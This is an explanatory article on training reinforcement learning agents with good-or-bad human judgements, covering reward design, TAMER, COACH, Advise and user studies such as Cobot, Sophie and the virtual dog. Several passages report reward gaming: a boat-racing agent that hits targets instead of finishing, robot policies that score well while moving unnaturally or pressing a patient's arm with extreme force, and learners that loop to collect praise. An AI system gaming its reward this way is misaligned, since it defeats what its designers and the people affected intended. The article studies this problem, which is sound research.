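# Training agents with good-or-bad human judgements: learning and revising the reward function

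## What it means to train an agent by judging its behaviour

Training by evaluative feedback is a form of machine learning in which a person, the trainer, watches an agent act and signals how good or bad its behaviour was. The agent may be a robot, a video game character or a program that posts in a chat room. The trainer presses a button or says "good" or "bad", and does not have to show or explain what the agent should have done instead. The agent or its designer uses these judgements to work out what to reward.

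The method is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numbers that score its actions. Usually a designer writes the rule that produces those numbers before training starts. With evaluative feedback, a person's opinion of what the agent has just done replaces that rule or adds to it.

### States, actions and rewards

In a simple example, an agent starts at cell A in a corridor of four cells in a row: A, B, C and G. At every step it moves one cell left or right, except that moving left at A leaves it at A. The episode, meaning one run of the task, ends when the agent reaches G, which is where the trainer wants it to go.

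A *state* is the situation the agent has to act in. In the corridor, the state is the agent's cell, so $s \in \{A, B, C, G\}$. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the state is the image on the screen, or a short stack of images, since a single image does not show which way things are moving. An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent, which in the corridor means $a \in \{\text{left}, \text{right}\}$.

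A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each state $s$, so an agent that always heads right has $\pi(\text{right} \mid s) = 1$ in A, B and C. Agents usually keep some randomness while they learn, because they find out nothing about actions they never try.

A *reward function* gives a number to each step, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$. For grid-like worlds such as the corridor, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple hand-written one: −1 for every step and 1 for reaching the goal. The agent tries to make the total large, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count towards that total:

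$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The agent maximises only the next reward when $\gamma = 0$, and gives a reward a hundred steps away the same weight as an immediate one when $\gamma = 1$.

The *action value*, written Q, is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

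The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over any randomness. An agent that knows the action values of the best policy can pick the action with the highest Q in each state. A reward scores only one step, whereas an action value also counts the rewards that follow, so a step can have zero reward and still have a high value because of where it leads.

### Why a reward function is hard to write

The corridor task doesn't need a human trainer, but a reward for driving is much harder to specify. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what it has to cover: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passenger's comfort and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designer must measure each of these and combine them into one number. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would weigh them differently, and Knox and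 colleagues found no research on how to measure whether one way of combining them serves those people better than another.

Much of what makes a drive good also becomes clear only at its end, so designers are tempted to add small rewards along the way as hints. Of the 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 did this, for example by rewarding the agent for staying near the centre of the lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Such hints are usually right, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably, and an agent that optimises hard will follow the hint even in such cases. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent in a boat-racing game that found it could earn the most reward by hitting special targets along the track, and so never headed for the finish.

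Experts have this problem too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed expert practitioners designing rewards and found that they typically judged how good each action was in each state separately. But the agent maximises the sum of rewards, and rewards that look sensible individually can add up to favour the wrong behaviour. The experts also fitted their rewards too closely to the learning algorithm they were testing with.

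Large language models (LLMs) now write reward functions as code and revise them after seeing how the trained agent behaves. These functions are typically far better than those people write, but an agent can still score highly without behaving as the designer intended. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods of this kind on simulated robots. On its humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the simulated arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The only raters were two of the study's authors, but the researchers also scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable reward, so the benchmark's scoring rule is at fault,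 not just odd training runs.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had an LLM write reward functions from written descriptions of the goal for pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and highway driving. They compared how each resulting reward ranked 500 recorded runs with how the intended reward ranked them. Even an extremely detailed description often gave no closer match than no description of the reward at all. Rewards fitted to preferences between pairs of imagined outcomes came much closer, although a program or an LLM supplied those preferences in place of a human.

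### What a person can supply instead

Someone who cannot write down what they want may still be able to convey it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a household robot that has to learn where its new owners keep things. An owner could teach it in several ways:

- by demonstration: putting the plates away while the robot records what happens;
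- by correction: moving the robot's arm to the right shelf, or showing afterwards how the run should have gone;
- by comparison: watching two attempts and picking the better one;
- by judgement: watching one attempt and saying "good" or "bad".

Demonstrations and corrections provide more information than good-or-bad judgements because they show all or part of the right behaviour, but they also require more from the person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent which learns from demonstrations has difficulty outperforming the demonstrator, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to.

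To give comparisons or judgements, the trainer only has to watch the agent. Comparisons are easier to make consistently because the trainer judges each attempt against the other. But the two attempts must be similar enough to compare, which is awkward when every run starts from a different situation. A judgement needs only one attempt, and the trainer can give it immediately. But "good" has no fixed reference point, so the trainer has to keep their own standard consistent.

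Judging is easiest when the trainer can recognise good behaviour but not produce it, and has one agent to watch as it acts. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, who can help an athlete without being able to match them. They also cite agents that learned an Atari bowling game from human feedback and played better than their trainers. Judging also suits a robot with a body unlike ours, because no human can demonstrate how to move it. People's preferences matter too. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, reviewed by Kaufmann and colleagues, people liked ranking attempts when the agent had many possible actions, but preferred to make small corrections when the task was complex.

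Judging also fails when the judge can't see what matters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared human ratings of whether a robot had done its task with the benchmark score. The two agreed well for simple manipulation tasks such as pressing a button (a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less well for robots assisting patients (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). A viewer can see on video whether a button went down, but not how hard a robot is pressing on somebody's arm.

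### The training loop

Whatever the details, training with judgements goes round the same circle:

1. The agent acts according to its current policy.
2. The trainer watches and judges some of what it did.
3. The learning algorithm uses the judgements to update a reward model, which is a learned stand-in for the reward function, or to update the policy itself.
4. The agent's behaviour changes.
5. The trainer judges the new behaviour, and the circle starts again.

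In the corridor, a new agent might move back and forth between A and B. The trainer says "bad" when it goes left and "good" when it goes right. After a while, the agent goes right more often and reaches C, a cell the trainer has had little chance to judge. The trainer's judgements are therefore concentrated in the cells the agent visits, which depend on the earlier judgements.

Methods differ most in step 3. TAMER fits a model of the trainer's judgements and picks the actions that the model rates highest, while COACH uses each judgement to change the policy directly. Kaufmann and colleagues consider it impractical for most purposes to have the trainer act as the reward function and score every step, because this takes a great deal of effort, the agent has to wait for each answer, and people are poor at giving consistent numbers. With a reward model, the agent can keep practising while nobody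 is watching, using the model's estimate of how the trainer would have judged it.

Unlike a hand-written reward, a learned reward model changes during training. The agent's target changes with it, so an algorithm that converges too early will have optimised for an outdated reward. The trainer may change as well. Two early experiments, in which people with no special preparation trained a learning agent, showed how much trainers can change.

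### Cobot, a learner in a chat room

Cobot, described in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), was one of the first reinforcement learning agents to take its reward from people. It ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world whose users meet in rooms, talk, and act things out with typed verbs. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions: stay silent, start a topic in one of four ways, launch one of two kinds of "roll call" (a word game popular there), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Anyone present could type "reward" or "punish", and Cobot also counted gestures such as a hug or a spank, at a lower weight. It credited any feedback that arrived before its next choice to the current action.

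The researchers had Cobot learn each user's preferences separately and combine those of the users in the room. They expected a few people to do most of the training and did not want them to decide how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 reward or punishment events, about one for every twenty actions. Of the 254 users who gave them, 218 gave twenty or fewer, while one, "User M", gave 594. For most users Cobot learned almost nothing, and its choices on their behalf stayed close to random. For User M it learned to pick roll calls with probability 0.99. For "User S", who gave only 69 events, it learned to pick social commentary with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 by chance. When either user entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that user's preferences.

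Yet the average reward fell over the five months, which in an ordinary experiment would mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations: people grew bored with things they had once enjoyed, and satisfied users stopped giving feedback. The evidence for the second is fairly direct, since Users M and S both gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their tastes. For the first, the researchers rely on their own experience of LambdaMOO and admit that they could not easily quantify the change. Either way, they could not judge from the falling rewards whether Cobot was getting worse.

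### The virtual kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) looked more closely at the trainers. Their agent, Sophie, was a simulated robot that had to learn to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 states. Sophie used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience, with a discount factor of 0.75.

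Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal describe the first experiment more fully in a paper with the same main title. Eighteen people trained Sophie by dragging the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it. The instructions said that they could only give feedback, not tell Sophie what to do. All but one taught her the task.

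Many of them still used the reward to tell Sophie what to do. Fifteen of the eighteen gave rewards to the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it yet, so the reward can hardly have been praise and makes sense only as a request to pick it up next. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. Being able to click on an object may have encouraged this, but many said in interviews that they had been trying to guide her. The algorithm could not use this guidance because it counted every message as a score for what had already happened.

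The trainers also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8% on average). Most people did so even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie's behaviour merited it. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage her, or may have given up on negative messages because she did not visibly react to them.

Unlike Cobot's users, Sophie's trainers gave more feedback as time went on. They averaged 0.77 rewards per action, and by the third quarter of the session many were giving about one reward per action or more. Some explained that they had realised their feedback was working. The two findings can both be true because the circumstances were very different. Sophie's trainers took part in a single session and were paid 5 to 10 dollars depending on how well she baked, while Cobot's users interacted with it casually over months. Both findings conflict with standard reinforcement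 learning's assumption that the source of reward behaves the same from start to finish.

Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the agent to suit its trainers, letting them send guidance about its next action separately from feedback on its last one. In a second user study, several measures of learning improved significantly.

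## Deciding what a judgement stands for

Sophie's algorithm treated every message from a trainer as a reward and added it to the rewards that followed. But a judgement can mean other things. When the agent in the corridor steps right at B and the trainer says "good", the trainer may mean that the step was pleasing in itself, that it leads somewhere good, that it was better than what the agent usually does there, or that it was the correct move. The word is the same in all four cases, so the designer has to choose a meaning before the algorithm can use the judgement. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) lists this choice among the main challenges of the method, because it determines how a judgement changes the policy.

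### Four readings of "good"

In the formulas below, $f$ is the number the algorithm records for a judgement, for example +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad".

If a judgement is a reward, then $f_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of the trainer's judgements. The trainer only has to score each step, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work out the long-term consequences.

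A trainer who thinks ahead may already have counted those consequences. The judgement is then an optimal action value, $f = Q^*(s,a)$, where

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_{\pi} Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

is the total the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and behaves as well as possible from then on. Summing such judgements would count the future twice. Instead, the algorithm learns to predict the judgement for each state and action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

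*Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on teaching robot arms, describes TAMER in these terms. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes TAMER as learning a reward function, but adds that its feedback can be interpreted as optimal action values because the agent considers only the next step. The two descriptions are compatible because an agent that maximises a learned reward with $\gamma = 0$ makes the same choices as one that picks the action with the highest predicted $Q^*$, if both learned from the same judgements.

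The trainer may instead be comparing the action with the agent's usual behaviour. That comparison is the *advantage*:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s), \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a')$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ under its current policy, averaged over the actions it might take. The advantage is positive for an action that does better than this average and negative for one that does worse. An algorithm that treats $f$ as an advantage, such as COACH, makes the judged action more likely when $f$ is positive and less likely when it is negative, in proportion to the size of $f$.

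Finally, a judgement may be a label saying that the action is right or wrong. Trainers make mistakes, so the algorithm assumes that each judgement is correct with some probability $C$. It keeps a count $\Delta(s,a)$ of how many more times the trainer has called the action good than bad. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong before any feedback, the probability that it is right is

$$P(a \text{ is right in } s) = \frac{C^{\Delta(s,a)}}{C^{\Delta(s,a)} + (1-C)^{\Delta(s,a)}}$$

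With $C = 0.8$, one "good" gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94, and a "good" and a "bad" together give 0.5. Advise, an algorithm for policy shaping, turns these probabilities into a policy. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that Advise then multiplies this policy by the one the agent has learned from the task reward.

### The four readings in the corridor

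Suppose the corridor has a task reward of −1 per step and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so an action value is minus the expected number of steps. The shortest way from B to G takes two steps, so stepping right at B has an optimal action value of −2. Stepping left takes the agent to A, three steps from G, so its optimal action value is −4.

Now take an agent that goes left half the time at B and right everywhere else. If it steps right at B, it reaches G in two steps, so $Q^{\pi}(B,\text{right}) = -2$. If it steps left, it is back at B two steps later with nothing gained. Its expected total from B therefore satisfies

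$$V^{\pi}(B) = \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-2 + V^{\pi}(B)\right)$$

which gives $V^{\pi}(B) = -4$. The advantage of stepping right is $-2 - (-4) = +2$. Once the agent always goes right, $V^{\pi}(B)$ rises to −2 and the advantage of the same step is 0.

| Meaning of the judgement at B | Right, while the agent wavers | Left, while the agent wavers | Right, once it always goes right | Left, once it always goes right |
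|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Optimal action value | −2 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Advantage | +2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Label | right | wrong | right | wrong |

A trainer who reported the task reward would give both directions the same score, and the agent could learn that right is better only by adding up the rewards over whole runs. Optimal action values separate the two directions, but both values are negative, and trainers don't give negative scores to a learner that is doing well. An agent that picks the action with the highest prediction needs only the order of actions within each state to be correct, so a trainer can say "good" for −2 and "bad" for −4 without changing the agent's choice.

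Zhang and colleagues divide methods into those that treat feedback as something like a reward and those that treat it as something like a value. The second group includes both optimal action values and advantages. But only the advantage changes as the agent learns, so the two lead to different expectations about how a trainer will behave later in training.

### Why advantages fade, and can change sign

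The fading follows from the definition. As the probability of an action approaches 1, the average $V^{\pi}(s)$ approaches that action's own value, and the difference between them approaches zero. In the corridor, if the agent goes left at B with probability $p$, the advantage of going right is

$$A^{\pi}(B,\text{right}) = \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

The advantage of going right is 2 when the agent goes left half the time, 0.67 when it goes left a quarter of the time and 0.22 when it goes left a tenth of the time. The advantage of going left stays at −2 because the detour always adds two steps. As the agent improved, a trainer whose judgements followed the advantage would gradually stop praising steps right but would criticise steps left as strongly as before.

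An action of middling quality can even be praised at first and punished later. For example, suppose a junction has three routes to the goal, of 10, 6 and 4 steps, and the agent makes no mistakes after the junction. While the agent almost always takes the 10-step route, its expected total reward is about −10, and the 6-step route has an advantage of about +4. Once it has learned to take the 4-step route, its expected total reward is about −4, and the advantage of the 6-step route falls to about −2, although that route's optimal action value has not changed. MacGlashan and colleagues derive the same reversal for any three actions of increasing quality.

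They also argue that trainers have good reasons to behave like this. Fading praise saves trainers effort and spares them from deciding when training ends and use begins. Praise for partial improvement guides the agent when the right behaviour is still too far away to find by chance. If the size of a judgement depends on how much the behaviour has improved, the agent can identify which changes matter most.

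### The virtual dog experiment

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge a learner relative to its current behaviour. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had each one train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow goal as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. They told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them how each kind of dog behaved. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog avoided the green but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided it.

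After every step, the participant set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "do nothing" in the middle, to praise and treats. The researchers coded its position from −50 to 50. Each dog made three runs from the same starting cell. In the first two it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third run every dog behaved alright, and the researchers compared the judgements of the first step of that run.

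| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating of the same "alright" step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The ratings after "bad" behaviour were significantly above zero, and those after "alright" and "good" behaviour were significantly below it. The "bad" group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 for both), but the difference between "alright" and "good" was not significant.

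The comparison is strong because every group judged the same step from the same cell. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback over time, but tiredness could explain that. Here all participants had watched the same number of runs, and tiredness would not turn praise into punishment anyway. The experiment therefore counts against any reading in which an action deserves the same judgement regardless of how the learner has been behaving, including judgements as labels and as optimal action values.

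It gives weaker support to the claim that people report advantages. If a dog has always behaved alright, another alright step is what its policy would do, so the step's advantage is zero, but participants rated it −18.3. An alright step should also have a lower advantage after good behaviour than after alright behaviour, but its average rating was slightly higher after good behaviour. People may have been comparing the dog partly with its past and partly with the behaviour they wanted.

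The dog's behaviour was also fixed in advance. Participants in the "alright" group saw it ignore their feedback from two runs, so their low ratings may partly reflect annoyance. Those in the "bad" group saw it seem to respond to their scolding and may have been rewarding it for listening. The researchers had also told everyone how good their dog was, so the experiment cannot show whether participants were relying on that description or on what they inferred from watching the dog. The result comes from a single step in one small grid, and MacGlashan and colleagues do not state the group sizes.

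### Reinforcement or communication

Another group of experiments tested the reading of judgements as rewards. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) examined whether people use rewards as incentives, which the learner will try to collect, or as signals of what they want it to do. The experiments looked for positive circuits, which are loops of behaviour that earn net positive reward. A trainer who expects the learner to collect rewards has to avoid these loops, because the learner will repeat them instead of finishing the task, but a trainer who is only marking each step as right or wrong has no reason to.

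The task was to teach a virtual dog to follow a path around the edge of a three-by-three grid to a house, without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single moves, each by a different dog, on a slider from shock (−1) to treats (1). One six-step loop took the dog most of the way along the path and then back through the garden to its starting point. On average, participants' judgements of those six steps added up to +1.20. The feedback of 36 of the 39 participants contained at least one loop with a positive total, even when scolding was weighed against praise using their own estimates of which mixtures a dog would accept. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the same experiment, identified only one participant whose feedback suited a dog that collects rewards.

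Fifteen people gave feedback consistent with labelling actions, praising correct moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 praised the dog for being on the path at all, even when it was walking away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they had not simply misunderstood it. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first, or expecting it to recognise types of tile.

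Positive circuits were about as common in physical feedback as in spoken feedback. In a follow-up with 80 people, half used only physical rewards and punishments (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half used only spoken ones. Positive circuits appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second.

Two further experiments used a single dog that improved over several days, whatever the trainer did. When it walked the six-step loop after two perfect days, the total feedback still averaged +0.67. After seven perfect days, the total was 0.19, not distinguishable from zero, and praise for correct steps had fallen but was still clearly positive. The trainers' behaviour was between reporting advantages and giving fixed labels. Trainers who reported advantages would have stopped praising a dog that no longer made mistakes, while trainers who gave fixed labels would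 have praised it as much as on the first day.

In the same experiments, trainers could estimate the agent's policy well by watching the agent, which answers the objection to the advantage reading that they cannot see the policy. Participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability correlated on average at 0.95 with how often it was programmed to choose correctly. They were worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before, with a correlation of 0.44 in the 2019 paper, although Ho and colleagues had reported 0.85 in 2015.

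In the last three experiments, each with 180 people, the learner responded to its trainer. Four kinds of learner tried to maximise the total reward, and two treated feedback as evidence of which policy the trainer wanted. The evidence-based learners started with a probability for every possible target policy $\pi^*$ and updated it after each judgement:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

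This approach reads a judgement as a label for a whole policy instead of a single action. People taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but they had more success getting the evidence-based learners to go into the house. The reward-maximising learners tended to go back and forth collecting praise, and trainers did not reduce the praise in response. People were generally worse at training learners that were better at maximising reward.

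The results were similar when the dog never acted at random, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy being taught to keep off a white carpet. In simulations, a program that gave rewards as incentives could teach all six kinds of learner, so the difficulty lay in the way people gave rewards. However, none of the six learners treated feedback as an advantage, so these experiments don't test whether people would have found such a learner even easier to teach.

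Later work is consistent with this. In four experiments, *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the message.

### What trainers assume about the learner

The reward-maximising learners in those experiments took future rewards into account. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) varied how much weight learners gave to those rewards. The researchers compared people's teaching with machine teaching, which computes the best sequence of lessons for a learner whose workings are known. They reasoned that people would teach best when the learner matched their assumptions.

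The task resembled the corridor, with a row of four tiles and a door at the right-hand end. The dog started on the tile next to the door, and the trainer had to teach it to head for the door from every tile. The trainer first had to teach the dog to move away from the door, so that it visited the other tiles, and then teach it to move towards the door. The best computed strategy took 11 steps on average.

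The researchers recruited 791 people, excluded 42, and asked each of the rest to train three dogs with at most 40 steps per dog. Some dogs used Q-learning with different discount factors and moved 90% of the way towards each new estimate. Others ignored the future and added up or averaged all the feedback they had received for each action. Before giving a judgement, half the participants could see how it would change the dog's preferences.

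| Learner | Success rate, preview shown | Success rate, no preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0$ | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.45$ | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Adds up feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Averages feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% |

People did best with the dog that considered only the latest judgement and quickly forgot earlier ones, though their successful attempts still took about 21 steps. The preview did not significantly change the success rate. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume the learner is predictable and that they can steer it from one moment to the next.

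Ignoring the future was not enough to make a dog easy to train. The dogs that added up or averaged feedback also ignored it, but they were much harder to train than the Q-learner with $\gamma = 0$, probably because they kept counting old judgements. If a trainer has praised a summing dog five times for going left, later feedback has to outweigh all five before the dog will change direction. This task probably exaggerates the problem because it forces every trainer to reverse a lesson, but any trainer whose standards rise as the agent improves will face it to some degree.

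The comparison with the best strategy is a little unfair to people. The proof that an ideal teacher can train all the Q-learners equally fast assumes the teacher can give rewards of any size, but participants' sliders stopped at −1 and 1. The researchers also left out 203 dogs that had learned in fewer steps than the best strategy needs on average, because they attributed those results to luck.

### The case for each reading

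These experiments are the strongest evidence against treating judgements as rewards. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives another argument, using the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. If the praise were only a reward, the student should stop writing that way once the mentor no longer reads the work. But people often carry on, because they have taken the praise as information about good writing.

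Treating a judgement as a reward is still useful in some cases. The same paper gives the example of a hive whose bees are usually away but sting badly when they are home. An agent learns the average danger faster from a mild scolding on every visit than from the occasional sting. Treating judgements as rewards also suits a trainer who is scoring immediate results and wants the agent to work out how to get more good ones.

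The main argument for treating judgements as optimal action values is that people naturally look ahead. *APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) trained a wheeled robot to choose settings for its navigation software, such as its top speed, by predicting which would earn the best judgement. The robot maximised only the next judgement, on the assumption that a person watching it already considers where its actions will lead. It navigated better than it did with the default settings, in simulation and on physical obstacle courses. This reading avoids positive circuits because the agent never adds judgements together, but it requires trainers to have a stable standard, which the virtual dog's trainers did not.

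Treating judgements as labels requires the least from the trainer, who only has to get the sign right and can make occasional mistakes. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, allowing for mistakes helped Advise outperform other methods when a program supplied the feedback, and a later study confirmed the approach with human trainers. However, the count $\Delta$ treats every disagreement as a mistake. If a trainer praises a middling action early on and punishes it later, the two judgements cancel out and leave the algorithm with no information about the action, even though each was right when it was given.

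An algorithm that treats judgements as advantages can use both, because each one applies to the policy the agent had at the time. It also copes well with a trainer who stops giving praise once the agent has learned the behaviour, since no feedback means no change to the policy. However, the judgements go out of date. Praise for the six-step route is correct only while the agent is still taking the ten-step one, so an algorithm that stores that praise and learns from it again later will teach the agent the wrong thing.

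## Collecting judgements: buttons, delays and silence

Whichever meaning the designer chooses, the algorithm needs each judgement as a number attached to an action. But trainers press a key a moment after the agent acts, when it may already be doing something else, and often they press nothing. The interface limits what trainers can express, and the algorithm has to infer which action they meant and whether their silence meant anything.

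### Keys, sliders and ratings

The simplest interface is a pair of keys. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, which introduced TAMER, Knox and Stone (2009) gave trainers one key for positive feedback and another for negative. A trainer can press either without looking away from the agent and doesn't have to decide how good the action was. But a barely acceptable move and a perfect one get the same score.

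Trainers can express degrees with the same keys if the program adds up repeated presses. MacGlashan and colleagues did this when they tested COACH on a wheeled robot, using a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons worth +1, +4 and −1. However, the total then depends on how fast the trainer presses, and an algorithm that treats it as an exact score can go wrong. To demonstrate this, they ran TAMER on the same robot and taught it to stay still when shown a pink ball, using many rapid presses, and to drive forward when shown a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, so they rewarded it with a single press, and it drove forward. After the earlier presses, TAMER predicted a large score for staying still, so the single press lowered its estimate to below the one for driving forward.

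Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, doubt that the number of presses reveals much about an action. The number may instead reflect the trainer's frustration or opinion of the agent's overall performance. Their algorithms use only the last press after each action, which lets a trainer correct a mistaken press immediately but discards any information about how good or how bad the action was.

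A slider lets the trainer give a graded score in one movement. The virtual dog's trainers had to set the slider after every step, so the researchers never had to interpret a missing answer. But the dog had to wait each time, which is impossible for a robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds. A continuous signal, such as the one GUIDE uses, can keep up with a moving agent, but the trainer has to keep attending to it.

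A trainer can also watch a whole episode and rate it once. They can then take the outcome into account, and their reaction time doesn't matter. But one rating for hundreds of actions gives little indication of which ones were good. With TAMER, an attentive trainer judges an action within moments, so the algorithm only has to consider the last second or so to work out what the judgement refers to.

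### The instructions for TAMER's Tetris trainers

What people do with an interface also depends on what the researchers tell them. Knox and Stone published the instructions they read to people who trained an agent to play Tetris, the game of fitting falling pieces into rows, and these are a useful model. The agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could judge each placement separately. The rules were:

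- While a piece is falling, judge where the agent put the previous one, and never judge a move before it is complete.
- Press "p" for positive feedback or "n" for negative, several times for a stronger judgement.
- Give no feedback on a move if you prefer.
- Ask for a different game speed if you want one.

After a first practice period, the researchers gave trainers two pieces of advice. If the agent had a bad habit, the trainer should punish anything related to it. If the agent wasn't doing something the trainer wanted, the trainer should punish more and praise less until it did, and then praise it heavily. This works because punishing the action TAMER currently scores highest eventually pushes its predicted score below that of another action, and the agent tries that action instead. Trainers could then practise for as long as they liked before the session that counted.

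Trainers got more preparation for Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They first drove the car themselves until they knew what a fast run looked like, because Knox and Stone worried that people would settle for a car that merely reached the top. The researchers also warned them not to reward an action before it happened. Sophie's trainers had done something similar in the virtual kitchen when they rewarded bowls she had not yet picked up.

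Such coaching probably improves the feedback, but it also means TAMER's early results come from people who had practised and knew something about how to train it. Knox and Stone also offered the best Tetris trainer a choice of vodka or dinner, which gave some of them an extra reason to concentrate.

### Which action a judgement is about

In Mountain Car the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assume that people take at least 0.2 seconds to respond, citing laboratory measurements of how quickly people find things in a display. If the algorithm attached each judgement to the latest action, it would therefore always pick the wrong action.

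Their solution is to spread the judgement over recent actions in proportion to the probability that the trainer meant each one. Suppose the judgement arrives now, and step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds ago and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds ago, with $t_0 = 0$ for the present. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of a delay of $x$ seconds, the step's credit is

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} p(x)\,dx$$

This is the probability that the trainer was responding to something that happened during that step. The credits add up to 1.

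For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The density is $1/0.4 = 2.5$ inside that window and zero outside it. A step's credit is therefore 2.5 times its overlap with the window, in seconds.

| Step | When it happened | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s ago | 0 s | 0 |
| One before | 0.15 to 0.30 s ago | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
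| Two before | 0.30 to 0.45 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Three before | 0.45 to 0.60 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

TAMER then multiplies its prediction for each of these steps by the step's credit, adds up the results and compares the total with the actual judgement. If the judgement is "good", worth +1, TAMER adjusts its model to bring the total closer to +1.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) uses the same integral with a much wider window of 0.2 to 4 seconds. It also applies the credits differently, comparing the prediction for each step with the whole judgement and weighting each comparison by the step's credit. A "good" therefore pulls the prediction for every step in the window towards +1 separately, instead of pulling the weighted total of the predictions.

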